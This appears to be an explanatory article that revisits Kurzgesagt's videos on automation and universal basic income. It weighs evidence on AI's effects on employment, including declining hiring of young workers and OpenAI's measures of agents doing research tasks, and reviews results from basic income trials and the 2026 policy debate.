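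Professional chess players still have work, though, because audiences want to watch people. Susskind accepts that some tasks will always remain for people, but doubts there will be enough demand for those tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work. Economists can also argue from comparative advantage that even if machines were better at everything, companies would use their limited computing power where it was worth most and leave other work to people. That would not guarantee good wages, and the argument weakens as computing gets cheaper.

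Susskind presents a lasting shortage of work as a possible scenario for later in the century. Until then, he expects there to be jobs that many displaced workers can't or won't take because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or don't want that kind of work. Kurzgesagt's argument follows the same logic but on a much shorter timetable.

### Original research as a test

The economists' reply therefore depends on which tasks machines can't do. The r/economics FAQ predicts some of these, including "conducting original research", which it says requires a general intelligence that "we simply can't encode into a machine process". It also lists conditions that make a task suitable for automation, such as large sets of examples and no need for long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge.

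OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures how much of the company's own research its agents can do. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

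OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. Completing an afternoon's task is also easier than choosing a research question and pursuing it for a year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". But the FAQ claimed that machines couldn't do research at all, and that was wrong within seven years. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

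### Radiologists and bank tellers

Kurzgesagt names several occupations in which machines were becoming as good as people, and says that "fewer and fewer humans will be doing them". Employment has since risen in one of these occupations and fallen in another.

Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from about 31,000 in 2014 to about 36,000 in 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the profession. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Reading images is only part of the job, and *The economic effects of automation aren't what you think they are* counts at least 28 other tasks. This growth isn't clear evidence that automation created work for radiologists, because an ageing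 population needs more scans and hospitals generally require a doctor to sign the report whatever the software finds.

Bank tellers were the economists' favourite example. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of tellers rose. The FAQ still included this example in 2019, when it was already out of date. The United States had about 500,000 tellers in 2016 and about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects the decline to continue. Cash machines had automated one of the tellers' tasks, but online banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch.

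Kurzgesagt was therefore right about tellers, though machine learning contributed little to the decline in their jobs. Banking apps rely mostly on conventional programming. The case is also a problem for the economists, since it shows that a job can survive the automation of its main task for thirty years and then shrink quickly.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on LLMs and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), whose co-author Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote one of the two books behind the video. The paper uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work an LLM could do, then compares employment by age.

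Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work.

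Earlier versions of the study used a different method and reported gaps of 13% and 16%. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, and it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

The pattern fits part of Kurzgesagt's argument. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on written knowledge, such as that in textbooks and procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice, so machines seem to have learned first from what people had written down.

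Whether AI caused the gap is less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the theory that expensive borrowing caused it.

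Other studies have found less evidence of job losses. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several, including earlier work by Bharat Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists. Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose on average in exposed sectors but fell where AI could replace workers more directly.

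The most precise negative result comes from a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average. They found no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before agents that can carry out long tasks came into wide use.

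Young workers may suffer most from AI even though it often helps beginners most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a field study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices far more than that of experienced workers. But an employer whose juniors each get more done can either take on more work or hire fewer juniors, as in the 167-unit calculation. The Stanford data suggest that many employers in exposed occupations have hired fewer.

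The United States as a whole has not seen mass unemployment. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when the video came out, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers dismiss well over a million people a month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, but it also leaves out the young people they never hired.

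Some critics think job counts don't capture the main harm. Merchant (2026) argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI has not replaced tens of millions of workers and is "mostly making them miserable", as managers push it on staff who increasingly dislike it.

### AI imitations of Kurzgesagt

The narrator's list of threatened occupations did not include animators, but by December 2026 people were using AI tools to make look-alike Kurzgesagt videos and upload them to YouTube. Jason Kottke, whose blog shared the automation video in 2017, quotes the studio's response in *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (2026). Kurzgesagt calls the imitations "literal garbage" and says the people behind them are threatening its existence.

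In 2017 the studio used its own small team as an example of how few people a modern media company needs. The imitators may need even fewer. So far they compete for the studio's audience, which is closer to what Frey and Osborne expected for creative workers than to outright replacement.

Kurzgesagt argues that people learning to draw, write or animate improve by carrying on even though they can tell that their work isn't good yet. Its larger concern is that generative AI will let them skip that stage.

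## Universal basic income in the follow-up video

Kurzgesagt's automation video mentions universal basic income (UBI) only near the end, as one possible solution, and leaves the details to a second part. That video, "Universal Basic Income Explained – Free Money for Everybody?", came out six months later. Scott Santens, an American writer who campaigns for basic income, helped with it. In *Top 10 Basic Income Videos of 2017*, Santens (2017) calls it a follow-up to the automation video and says the studio asked him for feedback on the script. The narrator doesn't mention his involvement. The video presents objections to UBI and stops short of endorsing it.

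The follow-up video has very little about automation. Robots appear once in the subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for language learners, in a list of things a government could tax. Kurzgesagt argues for basic income mainly as a remedy for poverty and badly designed welfare, so it gives little direct answer to the first video's question about who will buy what the machines produce.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

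The video focuses on a minimum UBI, which for the United States means $1,000 a month, untaxed and paid on top of any earnings. The narrator says this would lift people above the poverty line, but the official line for someone living alone in 2017 was $12,060 a year, $60 more than the UBI would provide.

The main argument is against means-tested welfare, which goes only to people with low incomes. The narrator says that its conditions, such as compulsory courses and job applications, waste people's time, and that such welfare can punish them for working. In the video's example, someone receives $1,000 a month and loses all of it if they earn a single dollar. Taking a job that pays $1,200 adds only $200 to their income. If tax and travel cost $250, they end up with $950, which is $50 less than they would have without the job. With a UBI, they would keep the $1,000 and have $1,950.

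This compares basic income with the harshest kind of welfare. Many programmes, including American food stamps, withdraw support gradually as earnings rise. If the $1,000 benefit shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the worker would lose $600 of it and have $1,350 left after the same costs. The $1,950 is also too high if the government funds the UBI by taxing wages. But there is evidence that the trap exists. The economist Craig Riddell reanalysed 1970s trials in Denver and Manitoba that replaced ordinary welfare with a payment that shrank gradually as earnings rose, and found that people previously on welfare worked more.

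The narrator suggests two main ways to pay for a UBI. A government could abolish existing welfare, which would save on administration but might leave many people worse off. Or it could raise taxes, especially on the very rich, or tax financial transactions, capital, land, carbon or robots. The narrator gives no total cost and says UBI is "not necessarily expensive".

The video also covers several objections to UBI. People might refuse hard and dirty jobs, though the narrator answers that workers could demand better pay for them. A single payment would be easier for a government to cut than many separate programmes, and populists could campaign on changing it. A sum that is comfortable in the countryside doesn't go far in an expensive city. Work also gives many people friends, status and a sense of purpose. The narrator concludes that "we don't know yet" whether UBI is a good idea and calls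 for more research and bigger trials.

### Drinking and working

The narrator cites a 2013 World Bank study to show that poor people don't waste cash on drink. The study is almost certainly Evans and Popova's *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, which reviews research on whether cash payments raise spending on alcohol and tobacco. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reports that 12 of the review's 44 estimates showed a significant fall in this spending and only 2 showed a significant rise. Most of the rest showed no clear change, so the narrator is right that the money doesn't go on drink but overstates the finding by adding that "the opposite is true". The data come from Latin America, Africa and Asia, and may not apply to someone receiving $1,000 a month in Ohio.

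The narrator says that in Canadian test runs in the 1970s, around 1% of recipients stopped working, mostly to look after their children, and that people cut their hours by less than 10% on average. Hum and Simpson (1993) explain in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* that Canada ran one such experiment, in Manitoba, and that it tested a negative income tax. Under this system, payments shrink at a set rate as a family earns more. This can discourage work both by making people better off and by reducing how much they gain from each extra dollar they earn. A UBI has only the first effect, before counting the taxes needed to fund it.

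In the usual summary of the Manitoba results, men worked about 1% fewer hours, married women 3% fewer and unmarried women 5% fewer. These figures agree with the narrator's "less than 10%", but the narrator's claim that 1% stopped working may come from misreading the figure for men's hours.

Other analyses found larger reductions in work. Calnitsky and Latner (2014) found that labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points in the town of Dauphin, where every resident was eligible. They attributed nearly 30% of the fall to the community setting, since people may find it easier to stop working when their neighbours can too. Riddell's reanalysis of the 1970s trials also found much larger reductions in work than most economists had accepted, and substantial gains in happiness and marital satisfaction in Manitoba. The video's figures fairly reflected the common view in 2017, but they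 now look too low.

### The 12% rise in GDP

The narrator's strongest economic claim is that a UBI of $1,000 a month could make US GDP 12% larger over eight years, because poor people would spend more. The figure comes from *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017), a Roosevelt Institute paper published four months before the video. The paper simulated several versions of the policy and found that GDP would be 12.56% higher after eight years if the government borrowed all the money.

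The borrowing, which Kurzgesagt doesn't mention, conflicts with what the narrator has just said, that a UBI wouldn't raise prices because it only moves existing funds from one place to another. But when the Roosevelt economists modeled the same UBI funded by taxes on households, their basic model showed no growth, since the government took back as much as it gave out.

They then allowed for poor households spending more of any extra income than rich ones. They assumed that the poorest fifth spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and the richest 1% spend 30 cents, so moving $100 from the top to the bottom raises spending by $60. The tax-funded version then did produce growth, but only 2.62% over eight years, as Morris (2017) reported in *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%*. Prices also rose, even in the tax-funded version, although the narrator had promised no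 extra inflation. In all their simulations, the policy added less than half a percentage point to annual inflation.

The paper also gives the cost that the video leaves out. Paying 249 million adults $12,000 a year would take about $2.99 trillion, or 120% of what households were paying in federal taxes. Much of this would go back to the people who paid it, so the net cost is smaller. In the tax-funded version, average tax rates rise by 11 percentage points for the middle fifth of households and by 35 points for the top 1%, and most households still gain overall.

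All these results assume that the economy has plenty of unused capacity, that people don't work less when they receive the money, and that higher taxes don't change their behaviour. A writer at the Niskanen Center who is sympathetic to basic income compared the argument to the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model team at the University of Pennsylvania analysed a UBI of $6,000 a year and found that GDP would be 6.1% lower by 2027. In the Roosevelt model, GDP was about 6.5% higher when the money was borrowed. The two models differ on whether spending or supply holds the economy back and on how much damage government debt does, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

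The assumption of unused capacity would fit the future described in the first video better than it fitted 2017. If machines could produce more than households could afford to buy, giving people money would raise output with less risk of inflation. Kurzgesagt could have offered this as an answer to its own question but didn't make the connection.

### Trials since 2017

Researchers have since run many of the trials that the narrator called for. The closest match to the video's proposal is a study by the American nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, and the $1,000 payments raised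 recipients' household income by about 40%.

The recipients' participation in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners reduced their own hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Kurzgesagt had said that people in the Canadian trial used the extra time to go back to school or look for better jobs. Recipients in this study spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their jobs were no better, although younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

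These numbers come from a 2025 revision. The first version put the fall in employment at two percentage points, the figure Santens discusses in a reply to critics who called the trial a failure. Santens points out that payments began in late 2020, during the pandemic. The comparison group lived through the same pandemic, so the timing alone can't explain the difference, though people might respond differently in normal years. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no significant effect on employment among recipients over 30, so most of the reduction may have come from younger people.

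Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project") had a more encouraging result. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month with 1,580 who didn't. Recipients were just as likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. But with so few recipients, the study can't rule out a fall in employment of up to five percentage points, which is more than the American study found. It also included only people who lived alone and were not unemployed at the start.

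Vivalt and colleagues describe two other American trials, with smaller payments, that found no significant effect on employment.

| Trial | Recipients | Monthly payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 years | participation down 3.9 points; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany | 107 | €1,200 | 3 years | no change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
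| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $400 | 9 months | no significant effect |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | 400 | $333 | 6 years | no significant effect on mothers' employment |

The widest review so far is *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. It counts 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. The thirty that had random assignment and published employment results showed an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points, but the four largest, which had more than half of all the recipients, showed an average fall of 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight, because many of the small ones lost touch with a third or more of their participants.

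Newer pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. In *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a New York Times reporter who followed some recipients told Marketplace that they could afford things like a child's birthday party at an amusement park. One woman supported her mother and sister as well as her son. These stories show what the money meant to people, but there are no employment figures to go with them.

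### Why the trials can't test a world without jobs

All these trials took place in economies where most people who wanted work could find it, and they measure how many people choose to work less when given some extra money. After mass job loss, that choice would matter much less because there would be too few jobs anyway. The main problem would be whether people could live on the payment. Households in the OpenResearch study earned about $29,900 a year beforehand, so an extra $12,000 brought them to roughly $42,000, while a single adult who had lost all other income would have only the $12,000.

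The money in a trial also comes from outside, usually from donors or a government grant. A national UBI would need taxes, and governments raise much of their revenue from wages, which would shrink as more people came to depend on the payment. Governments would have to tax profits, capital or machines instead, and no trial has tested how that would affect investment.

A small trial also cannot show what happens to rents, prices and wages when everyone gets the money. Bernhard and colleagues treat the supply of job offers as fixed, which is reasonable for 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, but say the effects of a large scheme are "harder to predict". The Dauphin results suggest that people may also respond differently when a whole town is eligible. Someone who knows the payments will stop in three years has a good reason to keep a job they might leave if the income were permanent.

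### Basic income in the AI debate of 2026

LLMs haven't caused mass unemployment, but the prospect has brought basic income back into politics. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Amodei as suggesting a UBI paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that before any permanent fall in demand for labour, Amodei would give employers tax incentives to keep staff and compensate people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

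Elon Musk wants a "universal high income" in the form of federal cheques. Altman has become less keen on cash. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him as saying he "used to be really excited about things like UBI" but would now prefer people to own a share of what AI creates. An ownership share would rise with the profits of AI companies, whereas politicians would have to keep voting to raise a fixed payment. However, the share could also lose value when people needed it most.

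Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said basic income deserves serious consideration, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Mureithi also reports a much milder forecast from the head of the country's employment agency, who expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. That would call for retraining and temporary support more than for a permanent income for everyone.

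In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) supports a UBI as a way to share the wealth AI produces, even if AI doesn't cause mass unemployment. Mureithi writes for the Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that promotes UBI. Mureithi also cites Martin Ford, who still argues that consumers without wages will need another source of spending money. However, Mureithi worries that technology companies may use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for automation while keeping most of the gains.

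Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI policy at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more suspicious of basic income. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) suggests that some AI enthusiasts favour it because they think most people's efforts "aren't really worth anything", and points out that whoever provides the money can cut it off. She argues that employment gives people security because others depend on them. Kurzgesagt's narrator had raised a similar concern about the power a single payment gives a government. That concern becomes more serious if machines do most of the work, since people whose labour nobody needs can't go on strike. But employment can't protect people if the jobs disappear, so Bryson's argument is a better case for keeping people in work as long as possible than for leaving them without an income afterwards.
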